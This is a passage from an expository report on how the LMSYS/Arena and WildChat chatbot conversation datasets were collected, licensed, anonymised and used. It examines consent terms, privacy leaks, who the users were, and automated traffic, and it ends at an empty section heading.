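The experiment that compared LMSYS-Chat-1M with ShareGPT helps show which parts of the conversations were valuable. HighQuality-7B, the model that nearly matched Vicuna on MT-bench, learned only from conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Zheng and colleagues also used users' votes to select 39,000 conversations with open models, and trained a second model on them. It scored 5.86 on the same test, compared with 6.03 for HighQuality-7B and 3.95 for the underlying Llama 2 model without any such training.

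Zheng and colleagues concluded that the users' questions were about as good as ShareGPT's, and that the open models' answers were the weak point. Part of HighQuality-7B's score therefore came from the answers of commercial models, whose makers had not intended them to help a rival. The scores may be slightly too high because some users might have pasted in questions from the test.

The questions were also useful for testing models. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate how well each one would test a model, and checked the ratings against users' votes. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in 52% of comparisons on a sample of highly rated questions, but in only 22% on a sample of poorly rated ones. The researchers then built a test from 200 of the hardest questions, and it separated commercial models from open ones well by the standards of 2023.

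### From a university site to a company

For a while the project continued to run like academic research. LMSYS (2024) planned to periodically publish a fifth of its voting data, including the questions and answers. Model companies could ask for part of this fifth early, but only for conversations that included their own model's answers.

The site then became a business. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, says Arena Intelligence Inc. formally launched in April 2025. LMArena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2025) named the company as the site's operator that September, and the site is now called Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Users still pay nothing, and some of the models they try are unreleased and appear under code names.

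The agreement has grown from a few lines into a long contract. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), merely browsing the website counts as accepting the terms. Users keep ownership of their conversations but give Arena a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use, publish and make money from them, and let it pass these rights on to others. The licence is subject to any account settings that Arena chooses to offer. Arena and the companies whose models it hosts may use the conversations to improve their products.

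The contract gives a user who changes her mind no general right to take back the licence, even if Arena agrees to delete her conversation.

Arena bans automated access. It also forbids users to enter personal information, sexual content or anything about an identifiable person without that person's permission. The student who pastes in her friend's letter would break these content rules, and her promise that she had the right to share it would be false. She would be responsible for the breach, but the letter could still end up in the logs.

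Arena's statements about privacy are hard to reconcile. In an earlier FAQ, LMArena assured users, "We never share any personal information, just the conversation and votes." This was never a safe promise, because the conversation may itself be personal information. In the current FAQ, Arena instead promises to de-identify whatever it shares so that nobody can link it to the user. But Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) is a more prudent guide to the risk, because there the company reserves the right to publish data "including personal information" and tells users not to enter anything they would not want to see in public.

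The policy also allows Arena to give conversations and other personal information to model developers for their own product development. It omits the 2024 limits, under which a company received only conversations with its own model, and only from data that LMSYS was going to publish. Arena collects prompts in every mode, including when a user talks to a single model and casts no vote.

Developers have good reason to want these conversations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how companies with more models and more head-to-head comparisons on the site may gain an advantage in its ranking, for example by adapting their models to the questions users tend to ask.

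The site still shares some of its data with the public. By April 2025 it had released 1.5 million user prompts for research, according to LMArena (2025). That July it added 140,000 conversations, dated 17 April to 25 July in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The FAQ nevertheless tells users that Arena does not release full conversation logs. Arena has also published data from its leaderboards.

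Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists the July 2025 release under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, the kind named in LMSYS's short terms. Researchers should not treat the release as an update of LMSYS-Chat-1M, because the two collections differ even though both came from the same site. Suh and Chang's classifier correctly identified which collection an English conversation came from 77.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

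## WildChat: a free GPT-4 service with a two-step agreement

WildChat offered users a simpler exchange than LMSYS did, with no voting or ranking. From April 2023, anyone could open one of two chat pages on Hugging Face, click through two screens of terms and use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for free. GPT-4 was the more valuable offer, since OpenAI charged $20 a month for the version of ChatGPT that included it. Users needed no account and did not have to give any personal details, according to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that hosts the project's website.

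### What the service cost

Yuntian Deng, one of the researchers, ran the pages. Another Hugging Face user copied the code for his GPT-3.5 page, *Chat-with-GPT*. The copy shows that the page sent every request to OpenAI with a key that charged the researchers' account. When they reached OpenAI's usage limit, they could switch on a red notice asking people to come back in a few days.

The researchers suspended GPT-4 from July to October 2023 because they lacked the budget, so the conversations from that period come from GPT-3.5.

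The bill can be estimated from token counts in *(InThe)WildChat*, an early version of the WildChat paper. Zhao, Ren and colleagues report averages of 206 tokens per user message and 398 per reply for conversations up to November 2023. OpenAI then charged 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens for the standard GPT-4, and at most a fifth of a cent per 1,000 tokens for GPT-3.5, so a turn cost about three cents on GPT-4 and an eighth of a cent on GPT-3.5. The 1.65 million turns in that version would have cost about $2,000 if all had used GPT-3.5 and almost $50,000 if all had used GPT-4.

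These figures exclude the earlier messages that the page resent with every turn. With those included, a three-turn conversation of average length cost about 14 cents on GPT-4 rather than nine. The token counts are also approximate because the researchers used Llama 2's tokenizer, which splits text differently from OpenAI's.

Some users doubted that they were getting GPT-4. Hugging Face's *Yuntian Deng* page, which lists discussions about Deng's projects, includes one titled "this is gpt3 not gpt4". Ai2 explains that GPT-4 might call itself GPT-3 when users asked which model it was, because it had learned mostly from text written before its own release.

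### The agreement, screen by screen

Before the chat window appeared, a visitor saw a box headed "User Consent for Data Collection, Use, and Sharing". The version that Deng used contained four numbered terms.

The first term allowed the researchers to collect what the user typed, the replies, and technical details such as the user's browser, operating system and IP address. The second allowed them to use the data for research, for security, to improve their services and to develop new products, "including commercial applications". The third allowed them to publish the data or share it with third parties, including the technical details. The fourth let them keep it "for as long as necessary", without specifying the purpose. A closing sentence asked anyone who disagreed not to use the app.

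When the visitor clicked "I Agree", her browser opened a small window with one more sentence: "I agree that my data may be published or shared." The chat appeared if she clicked "OK" and stayed hidden if she clicked "Cancel". The code kept no record of earlier acceptances, so she had to repeat both steps every time she loaded the page.

This notice was clearer than the one LMSYS placed below its chat window, where a user could miss it. Users had to click twice to reach WildChat's chat window by the normal route, and the second click concerned only publication and sharing.

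The service seems to have started without an agreement. The edit history in Deng's *ChatGPT* (2023) shows code changes between 30 March and 8 April 2023, and the published conversations begin on 9 April. A user on Hugging Face asked whether the agreement was valid for data sent before the researchers introduced it. Zhao and colleagues dropped 30,353 conversations, about 4% of those they had at that stage, because they had not obtained the user's agreement first.

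### How well the agreement meets the four tests

WildChat's users were better informed than ShareGPT's, at least formally. The agreement was short, and the pop-up stated the most important point plainly. But the text did not warn users to leave out names and other private details, or tell them that strangers might be able to search and read whole conversations.

The agreement was also only in English. In the million-conversation version of WildChat, 47% of turns were in other languages. Many of these users probably knew some English, since they had found an English page, and a browser's translation tool could have helped with the first screen. But someone who recognises an "I Agree" button may still not understand a paragraph about third parties and request headers. In the version that runs to November 2023, 51% of turns were in English, 18% in Chinese and 11% in Russian. With Chinese and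 Russian translations, the agreement would have been available in the language used in almost four out of five turns.

The page also did not include a question about the user's age. Some messages in the logs read as though children wrote them. Mireshghallah and colleagues quote one from a user who wanted to apologise to a friend for stealing his things in Minecraft, and another from a user who was lonely because their parents were divorcing. Without an age check, nobody can tell whether children or adults wrote these messages.

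Most users could refuse the terms, because OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 free on its own website. GPT-4 was harder to get elsewhere without paying. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT was banned. The offer left these people no worse off, but they had a stronger reason than other users to accept terms they disliked.

The agreement's main weakness was that users could not consent to some uses of their conversations and refuse others. They could not allow academic research but refuse use in commercial products, or let the researchers study the conversations but not publish them.

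Users also had no instructions for changing their minds. The agreement contained neither a contact address nor a word about deletion.

### Proving that a conversation is yours

Deng accepts requests to remove a conversation and asks for its ID, a reason, and any information that could help verify who wrote it (*Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full*, 2025).

A user must first find her conversation, which she can do by searching for her own words. Ai2 links to a search tool for the million-conversation version. Searching is easy if she remembers an unusual phrase, but harder if she asked for help with a common homework question. If a classifier flagged the conversation as toxic, it appears only in the full version of the newer dataset, and she would have to apply for access with a detailed justification to find it.

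Then she has to show that she wrote it. Quoting the conversation proves little, because anyone who has downloaded the dataset can do that. If the researchers kept the original IP address, she could show that hers matches, but home IP addresses often change and she may have moved. She could also supply a name that the researchers replaced with a placeholder, if they kept the original text.

None of this is conclusive, but it may not need to be, because someone who makes a false claim gains no access to anything and the dataset loses only one conversation among millions. The researchers can therefore accept people's claims unless somebody tries to remove conversations in bulk.

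### How the researchers anonymised the conversations

The researchers began with Presidio, a free program from Microsoft that looks for names, phone numbers and other personal details in text. They added their own search rules for strings with a regular form, such as email addresses, and made some corrections by hand. They used each IP address to work out the user's country and, where possible, state or region, then published a hashed version of the address.

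*Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* lists this location, the hashed address and a header for each user message. The header records the operating system, browser and language settings. Deng notes in the card that the header and the hashed address together help link conversations by the same person. These links help researchers count users, but they also bring together details that might not identify a person on their own, such as her town in one conversation and her employer in another.

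Conversations can sometimes be linked to the same user even after that user changes networks. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* found that near-identical story requests often came from different hashed addresses, probably because one person had used several networks or software that hides the address. The researchers merged such addresses into "inferred users" to avoid counting one prolific writer as many. They did not try to find out who anyone was, but someone who wanted to identify a user could start by merging addresses in the same way.

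The hashing may also be weaker than it looks. There are only about 4.3 billion traditional (IPv4) addresses. If the researchers used a standard hashing method without adding a secret value, anyone could hash all of them and look for matches. The card does not mention whether they added one.

Presidio, the software that masks personal details, is even less reliable. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that it often missed details that were not in a standard format. Suh and Chang found far fewer privacy placeholders in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which may be another sign that the software missed names.

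### What people disclosed

*Trust No Bot*, by Mireshghallah and colleagues, is the most detailed account of what remained after masking. They drew 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, taking only one from each hashed address so that a few heavy users would not dominate. They also left out conversations that began with the same 20 characters as another, and those in which the user typed fewer than 20 characters in total.

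The researchers then looked for private material in two ways. They ran a commercial detector from Microsoft's Azure service, which marks names, organisations, addresses and similar details. They also had GPT-4 label each conversation by task, such as translation or storytelling, and by sensitive topic. To check the labels, they read 20 conversations GPT-4 had placed in each category, and dropped the least reliable categories. In the topics they kept, 87% of the labels they checked were correct on average. This check does not measure how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 missed.

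The detector flagged something in more than 70% of the conversations. Most of what it flagged was names of people and organisations, and it also counted dates, web addresses and quantities, so the figure is not the share of users who revealed a secret. It found a person's name in 89% of requests for stories, where many of the names would have been invented. The names it found in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit or debug code are more worrying, as users may not have noticed them in the text they pasted.

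The topic labels pick up private matters that a name detector misses:

| Topic | Share of conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Academic and education | 29.9% | a reference letter giving a student's mark |
| Quoted code | 19.5% | a program containing an access token |
| Fandom | 14.0% | a screenplay about video game characters |
| Hobbies and habits | 8.7% | an apology for a theft in Minecraft |
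| Financial and corporate | 7.2% | a question about a fee on a bank statement |
| Sexual and erotic | 6.3% | a request for an erotic story in Russian style |
| Job, visa and other applications | 4.2% | an email to an embassy about a student visa |
| Healthcare | 4.1% | a question about the legal age for steroids |
| Personal relationships | 3.3% | a quarrel over a girlfriend's video |
| Emotions and mental health | 2.0% | loneliness during a parents' divorce |
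| Politics and religion | 0.7% | a question about overthrowing a government |

The table includes some material that isn't sensitive in the ordinary sense, such as homework questions, which count as academic, and jokes about cartoon characters, which count as fandom. Mireshghallah and colleagues put the share that mentioned sensitive matters such as sexual preferences or drug use at almost 15%, evidently using a narrower definition than the table's.

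Some finds were serious under any definition. The researchers dropped the detector's "passport number" label because it was so often wrong, but one of the numbers it marked was a real passport number. The strings marked as bank account numbers were mostly access tokens, which let a program log in to a service such as the messaging app Telegram. The researchers also read the email and postal addresses the detector marked and found that many belonged to real people.

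For comparison, the researchers ran the detector on ShareGPT conversations and found a similar mix of details. WildChat had already been masked once, so that masking probably caught only some of them.

Mireshghallah and colleagues sent their examples to WildChat's maintainers before publishing. Gupta and colleagues report that the maintainers took steps to remove the additional information, but it is not clear how far the clean-up went beyond those examples. Mireshghallah and colleagues studied only 5,000 of the million conversations, all in English, so removing everything they found would still have left most of the dataset unexamined.

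### What disclosure shows about understanding

A user who typed in her passport number just after agreeing to publication may not have read the agreement, or may have forgotten it. Perhaps she felt safe because the page never asked for her name, or decided that the help was worth the risk. Mireshghallah and colleagues leave open whether people knowingly traded privacy for access. They add that nobody can tell from the logs whether a user thought she was talking to the chat page, the model, OpenAI or the researchers.

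Some disclosures are better evidence than others of whether users understood the terms. A person who asks for an erotic story may understand them and rely on anonymity, since most of the embarrassment depends on someone connecting the story to her. An informed user has less obvious reason to include a working access token in her code, because a stranger who finds it may be able to use her account, and the chatbot could usually have fixed the program without it. Tokens therefore suggest that the people who pasted them were careless or didn't understand the terms, but they are little evidence about other users.

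The researchers could have tested users' understanding directly by asking some of them, after the second click, who might read their conversations. Mireshghallah and colleagues propose software on the user's own device that would look for private details and warn her before she sends a message. If WildChat had shown such warnings to a random half of its users, a sharp fall in disclosures among them would have suggested that many people had not been thinking about publication when they typed.

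### People who never saw the agreement

One user, apparently a student's teacher, disclosed the student's mark in a reference letter. Another pasted in a business message reporting what price a named person had accepted. Both users clicked "OK", and information about other people went into the dataset.

The agreement referred to "my data" and had no rule about other people's data. Such a rule would have done little by itself, as Arena's rule shows. The student who pastes in her friend's medical letter may not think of it as a disclosure, because she is trying to write an essay.

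Removing names automatically is especially difficult in fiction. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that when a user requests an explicit story, software can hardly tell whether the characters are invented or are people the user knows. Masking every name removes much of what makes the stories worth studying, but leaving the names in may expose a real person, such as a colleague named in a user's sexual fantasy.

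The removal procedure does not fit these people well either. *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* invites requests from those who believe their "own data" is included and from anyone who finds illegal content. A generous reading would cover the friend whose letter it was. But even if he found out about the conversation, he could not prove that he wrote it, because someone else wrote the messages to the chatbot.

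### From 570,000 conversations to 4.7 million

In an early conference listing, Zhao and colleagues reported a collection of 570,000 conversations. By 9 November 2023, it held 652,139 conversations from 191,256 IP addresses. The service had saved a log of the whole conversation so far after every turn, so the researchers started with 1.77 million logs. They discarded every log that was just the beginning of a longer one, along with some whose messages were out of order.

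Zhao and colleagues planned an open version of WildChat that excluded conversations flagged as toxic, and a complete version for approved safety researchers. They released WildChat under Ai2's ImpACT licences. In 2024 Ai2 moved it to ODC-BY, an open licence that mainly requires people to credit the source.

The million-conversation version, which runs to the end of April 2024, added information about users, including hashed IP addresses and locations. In the earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues had argued that conversations were hard to trace to users because the service required no account. The added information weakened that protection, although the agreement had allowed the researchers to publish even unhashed addresses.

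The version released in August 2025 contains 4,743,336 conversations and runs to the end of July. More than half of them used GPT-4o, a later model. Another 122,921 used o1-preview or o1-mini, early OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* also announces the release of the data-processing program, so that others can check the steps. Deng has kept the free service running, and by 2026 it offered a version of GPT-5, according to Gupta and colleagues.

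For the 2025 version, Deng added a scan for passwords and access tokens using TruffleHog, a program that looks for strings resembling such secrets and can test whether they still work by trying them on the relevant service. Deng removed the "verified" ones, which had passed this test. That deals with the most urgent danger, but the scan could have left behind tokens for services that TruffleHog couldn't test.

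Many datasets besides WildChat have this problem. The company behind TruffleHog scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them, as Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*. The company sells tools for finding secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but testing whether credentials work leaves less room for exaggeration than counting strings that look like credentials.

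Some copies of Zhao and colleagues' dataset were made before the scan. A computing cluster at the University of Massachusetts, for example, lists a copy that its staff downloaded in July 2024, and the link leads to a re-upload by a third party. Users can cancel an access token that appears in such a copy, but they have no similar way to protect themselves if it includes details of their divorce.

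### WildLlama and what the conversations taught it

The researchers showed early on that WildChat was useful for training. They further trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on conversations collected up to 16 July 2023. They used the same code and settings as Vicuna, the chatbot trained on ShareGPT, so that the comparison would be fair.

The resulting model, WildLlama, scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-bench, a test graded by GPT-4. Vicuna scored 6.13, Meta's Llama 2 chatbot 6.26 and GPT-3.5 7.94. In direct comparisons, WildLlama beat Vicuna 31% of the time, lost 20% and tied the rest. Against the Llama 2 chatbot it won only 12.5% of comparisons and lost 39%, although its average score was slightly higher. Meta had also trained its chatbot on people's preferences between answers, which Zhao and colleagues thought explained the difference.

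The result is now mainly of historical interest. Like LMSYS's experiment, it suggested that conversations collected with users' agreement could replace scraped ones, but neither experiment showed how much of the score came from OpenAI's answers.

A released version of WildLlama can also predict what the user will type, according to Ai2. That makes it useful for simulating users. But a model trained to reproduce users' messages may repeat personal details from them, a risk largely absent with Vicuna. Removing a conversation from the dataset does not remove what the model has already learned from it.

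Because of a programming oversight, the chat page let users submit empty messages, and the model sometimes replied as if it had been asked a question. *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* credits this behaviour with inspiring Magpie, a method in which researchers give a chatbot an empty message so that it produces questions. They can train other models on these questions without collecting anyone's conversations, but they cannot use them to learn what real people want.

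### How later researchers justify reading the logs

Two groups of literary and language researchers have explained why they think it is right to study WildChat. Gupta and colleagues cite the users' explicit consent and the public's need to know what people do with chatbots. *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, which shares two authors with that study, adds that outsiders cannot verify the statistics companies publish, while governments are debating rules for chatbots.

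Neither group obtained approval from a university ethics board. Gupta and colleagues did not seek it because the data was already public. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* concluded that its work was not human subjects research under the United States government's definition. The researchers had no contact with the users and argued that the users had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

That argument is only as strong as the agreement was clear. It is reasonable for an adult who read English and clicked twice to agree. It is weaker for someone who could not read the terms, and it does not work for the friend with the medical letter, who had no part in the exchange and every reason to expect his doctor to keep the letter private. An ethics board might well have approved both studies anyway, but it could have asked what the researchers would do if they came across such a letter.

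Gupta and colleagues note that even material people share in public can harm them if it reaches the wrong audience. They believe the risks to users have been reduced enough to justify the work, but accept that some remain.

Gupta and colleagues released the fiction-related conversations they identified and built a website for exploring them. Their paper also reproduces one user's successive story requests, with dates and times. If that user asked Deng to delete the conversations, Gupta and colleagues would have to remove them from their own copy separately, and the paper would still contain the excerpts. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* paraphrases its examples instead of quoting them.

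The researchers released only identification codes and labels, so anyone who wants to repeat their analysis must download WildChat from its official source and match the codes to the conversations. If Deng has deleted a conversation by then, its code matches nothing. This method takes the researchers little effort, and users do not have to track down every study that includes their words. However, someone with an older copy of WildChat can still match the codes to conversations that were deleted later.

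## WildChat: who came for the free access

Because WildChat's users were anonymous, researchers can only infer who they were from the conversations and the technical details that the chat page recorded. This evidence suggests that the users differed a good deal from a mainstream chatbot's customers, and that many of the later "users" were programs.

### What the technical details reveal

Each published conversation comes with a time and a rough location. Zhao and colleagues inferred the locations from IP addresses using the GeoLite2 database. The browser's language settings are another clue to where the user was.

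An address identifies a person only roughly. Everyone in a school may share one, and so may the customers of a VPN, a service that routes internet traffic through its own computers. A VPN also makes its customers appear to be wherever those computers are. One person may also have several addresses. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some addresses changed during a conversation while the browser details rarely did, so they did not always require matching addresses when piecing conversations together.

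The times are more reliable, and they can show a person's habits. Gupta and colleagues traced one user through more than 900 conversations over eleven months, most of them within a few weeks. This user began a time-travel story shortly before midnight, worked on it for almost an hour and returned to it the next morning. The technical details don't show how old the person was or whether anybody else read the stories.

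### Countries and languages

In the million-conversation release, 21.6% of users' addresses were in the United States, 15.6% in Russia, 10.0% in China and 4.6% in Hong Kong. Britain, Germany and France each had between 3% and 4%.

OpenAI apparently did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong at the time, though Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this. If so, about 30% of the IP addresses were in places where people could not simply open an account with OpenAI. The true figure could be higher or lower because VPNs hide users' locations.

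The languages also set WildChat apart from the two older collections. Zhao and colleagues ran the same language detector on all three and counted turns:

| Language | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.4% | 78.0% | 52.9% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 2.5% | 13.4% |
| Russian | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| French | 1.9% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Spanish | 0.3% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| German | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
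| Other | 4.9% | 11.3% | 14.7% |

People needed access to ChatGPT before they could post a conversation on ShareGPT, which may be why that collection contains almost no Chinese or Russian. But the copies in circulation had been filtered in various ways, which could have removed some of the conversations in those languages.

LMSYS-Chat-1M makes a better comparison, because its website was also free and required no account. Chinese and Russian still made up only 5% of its turns, compared with 25% in WildChat. The websites differed mainly in the models they offered. LMSYS's default was Vicuna, whereas every WildChat user got an OpenAI model. This suggests that Chinese and Russian speakers came to WildChat for OpenAI's models, although a popular post on a Chinese or Russian website could also explain the difference.

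The United States, Britain and Canada account for 27% of the addresses, but English accounts for 53% of the turns. Unless users in those countries wrote far more than everyone else, studies that keep only the English conversations include many from other parts of the world.

### The comparison with Bing Copilot

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with private logs from a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They studied people who used Copilot through its English-language interface between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of that year, so that most of the remaining users would be new.

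The researchers drew two samples of Copilot conversations. For the first, they took about 1,000 conversations a day to follow the whole population. For the second, they picked around 250 users who had been active on one day, 250 who had been active on two days, and so on up to 50 or more. The second sample had 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations, with enough heavy users to study. The researchers called users "low-activity" if they used Copilot on 1 to 10 days and "high-activity" if they used it on 26 or more.

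For WildChat, they used the newest release without conversations flagged as toxic and treated each hashed address as a user. To exclude shared networks, they dropped addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations, a fifth of the total. They also excluded conversations from September 2024 onwards, when automated traffic surged.

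GPT-4o-mini then assigned each conversation one of 30 topics and one of nine purposes, such as looking up a fact or generating text. The table shows some of the topics. The figures for high-activity Copilot users follow from the differences that Hicke and Tomlinson report:

| Topic | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
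| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Machine learning and AI | 1.4% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even people who appear in WildChat on only a few days wrote stories and programs far more often than occasional Copilot users did, and they rarely asked about holidays or shopping. On most of these topics, Copilot's heavy users fall between the two groups.

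Hicke and Tomlinson summarised such differences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how much knowing a conversation's topic helps in guessing which of two equally likely groups it came from. The divergence is zero if both groups have the same mix of topics, and it grows as the mixes overlap less.

To calculate the divergence, a researcher averages the two sets of percentages, measures how far each set lies from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. If one group talks about work 80% of the time and leisure 20%, and the other 40% and 60%, the average is 60% and 40% and the divergence is 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some programs use another scale or report the square root, so comparing values from the same study is safer than reading much into their size.

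WildChat's users resembled Copilot's high-activity users more than its low-activity users, in both topics and purposes. WildChat's mix of topics had a divergence of 0.19 from that of high-activity users and 0.28 from that of low-activity users. For the mix of purposes, the divergences were 0.26 and 0.34, respectively. The few addresses with hundreds of conversations cannot explain this, because Hicke and Tomlinson had removed them. The remaining addresses averaged fewer than one and a half conversations each.

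But Copilot is an imperfect comparison because it was part of a search engine. In the first ten days of the study period, 62% of its users' requests were to look up a fact and 5% were to reach a website. Part of the gap may reflect the difference between a search engine and a chatbot. ChatGPT's logs would be a better comparison, but outsiders cannot run the same classifier on them. The nearest substitute is chat histories that ChatGPT users were paid to donate.

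Suh and Chang avoided this problem by comparing WildChat with other chatbot collections. They removed duplicates and widely repeated prompts and had a language model label the topics. Arts and entertainment came up in 62% of conversations in the first WildChat release, compared with 43% in ShareGPT and 36% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. This suggests WildChat's users were unusually interested in these subjects, even for early chatbot users.

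Their classifier, which predicts the source of a conversation from the user's words, also shows that the collections already differ in the first message. Given all the user's messages, it could tell WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and *ShareChat* apart 72.5% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Given only the first message, it was still right 68.8% of the time. The chatbot had not yet replied, so its answers could not have caused the difference. Either different people came or the same kinds of people brought different requests.

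### How a few people can produce a third of the conversations

Fiction makes up about a third of WildChat's English conversations, but Gupta and colleagues found that its share is much smaller when each user counts only once.

The researchers began with a keyword search for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene", which matched 35% of the 573,453 English conversations. The search was too crude, since "script" often means a computer program and many people ask for fiction without using any of these words. They then set aside conversations that were probably not fiction and used an OpenAI model to judge from the opening exchanges of the rest whether the user had asked for something imaginary. Running the model took several days and cost almost $1,000.

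The three researchers also labelled 300 random conversations by hand. When the model labelled a conversation as fiction, it was right 97% of the time, and it identified 94% of the conversations the researchers had labelled as fiction. It classified 195,271 conversations (34%) as fiction. The definition was broad and included role-play, fan fiction and "what if" questions about characters from a television series.

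Gupta and colleagues estimated that the 12,947 addresses belonged to 10,082 users by merging addresses in the same state that had sent very similar prompts. About 200 of those users (2%) wrote more than 80% of the fiction conversations, which comes to more than 156,000 conversations, or over 770 each. When Gupta and colleagues took only one conversation from each user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%.

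An invented population of 700 people shows how both percentages can be right:

| Group | People | Conversations each | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask for fiction | 650 | 2 | 1,300 |
| Ask only for fiction, occasionally | 49 | 2 | 98 |
| Asks only for fiction, constantly | 1 | 572 | 572 |

Of the 1,970 conversations, 670 (34%) are fiction. Only 50 of the 700 people ask for it, so a sample with one conversation per person contains 7.1% fiction. One of those 50, the constant user, accounts for 85% of the fiction. Without this person, fiction would make up 7% of conversations.

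The 34% is the figure to use for estimating how much text a chatbot company must produce or check, while the 7.1% is the place to start for estimating how common it is for people to request fiction. The choice between these kinds of figures also affects other WildChat statistics, including those on toxic content, much of which is fiction.

The heaviest users often repeated themselves. The most prolific one started almost the same scene, based on the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, thousands of times over several months. Among the ten most prolific users, 85% of fiction conversations opened with a prompt that repeated or nearly repeated an earlier one. The average for all users with at least two fiction conversations was 42%.

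Merging addresses by similar prompts could exaggerate how concentrated use was. If 50 strangers in California paste the same popular prompt from Reddit, the method may count them as one heavy user. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but it hardly affects the count for someone who spends months on the same unusual plot. Without any merging, a person who writes from home, a library and a café would count as three people.

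### Requests sent by programs

The newest release has another kind of heavy user. Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 templates, each a set of at least 100 conversations that began with the same 500 characters. Together, the templates accounted for 39% of the 3.2 million conversations not flagged as toxic.

The most common prompt, which occurs 200,698 times, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat on Blockman Go, an online game platform. Others are requests to list the names in financial texts, translate recipes into French, check whether a text is a job advertisement, or write descriptions of films in Russian. These prompts seem to come from people using the chatbot like an API, with each request a step in their software.

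If the program using the Zexy template passed on messages from the group, WildChat also collected the words of the other players, who had probably never seen its consent agreement.

Nine of the ten most common templates appear mainly in bursts after September 2024. During these bursts, the numbers of conversations and addresses rose sharply, and the share of conversations from returning addresses fell. The programs, or the people running them, evidently used many different addresses. After Hicke and Tomlinson's filters, the newest release contains 1.8 million addresses, about nine times as many as the first release, but that does not mean nine times as many people used the service.

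The remaining common template asks for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and its use was more spread out over time. People may have copied it from a website. A template therefore does not prove that a program sent the request, and the 500-character rule misses programs that send short or slightly varied requests. When Hicke and Tomlinson removed all the templates, the bursts shrank by more than half but did not disappear.

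A stricter filter removes much more. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, wanted conversations typed by real people. They took the conversations in the newest release that were not in the first and removed duplicates, which left 1,016,665 English conversations. They then dropped every conversation whose first message contained a seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the collection, which left 247,830.

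Some of the 768,835 discarded conversations came from people rather than programs. The same rule removed 36% of the English conversations in the first release, which date from before the bursts. Many of those were probably pasted prompts and restarted stories. The rule removed 76% of the newer material, and automated use is the most likely reason for most of the increase.

### Why these people and programs came

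Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the surplus of power users to Hugging Face, the website that hosted the chat pages, but they did not test this. The free access itself may also have drawn them. Gupta and colleagues point out that the service lacked the usage limits of an ordinary ChatGPT account.

Free access is a convincing reason for the automated requests, because the saving grows with each one, while an occasional visitor saves almost nothing. Suh and Chang's data offers some support. Removing duplicates and repeated phrases eliminated 46% of the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which also came from a free site without accounts, compared with 7% in ShareGPT and 5% in *ShareChat*, whose users chose individual conversations to share. Size explains some of this gap, because a phrase is more likely to occur 100 times in a large collection.

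Free access alone does not explain how people used WildChat. It had been free for about a year and a half before the bursts began, so something else must have changed, such as the available models or the number of developers who knew about the page. Bing Copilot was also free, but its users asked for far fewer stories. The lack of a limit probably mattered more than the price to people who wanted to restart the same scene hundreds of times.

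Zhao and colleagues expected Hugging Face to attract people in IT, who would ask WildChat many coding questions. Programming and machine learning are more common in WildChat than among Copilot users, but creative writing is more common by a wider margin. Suh and Chang found technology in 45% of WildChat conversations, about the same as in LMSYS-Chat-1M and well below ShareGPT's 66%. The Hugging Face audience may explain why some users had the skill to send automated requests, but it does not explain why fiction was so common.

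Some users interested in fan fiction or role-play may have found the service through Reddit. Zhao and colleagues report that people had posted the chat page's address in several forums there, and a link in a forum on either subject would attract such users. The published browser details do not include the page a visitor came from, so nobody can count these arrivals directly. A researcher could still compare the dates of the posts with traffic on the following days. The links would not explain why some users stayed for months.

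Shared addresses are the weakest explanation. A thousand students on a university network can look like one heavy user, but this doesn't change the overall share of conversations about programming or fiction. It would also be strange for many people on one network to keep returning to the same pregnant video game character.

The suspension of GPT-4 from July to October 2023 provides a partial test of whether people came to avoid paying for it. If many did, they should have left in July and returned in the autumn, especially in countries where OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 free on its own website. People who came for anonymity or unlimited stories had less reason to leave.

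### Which research can rely on WildChat

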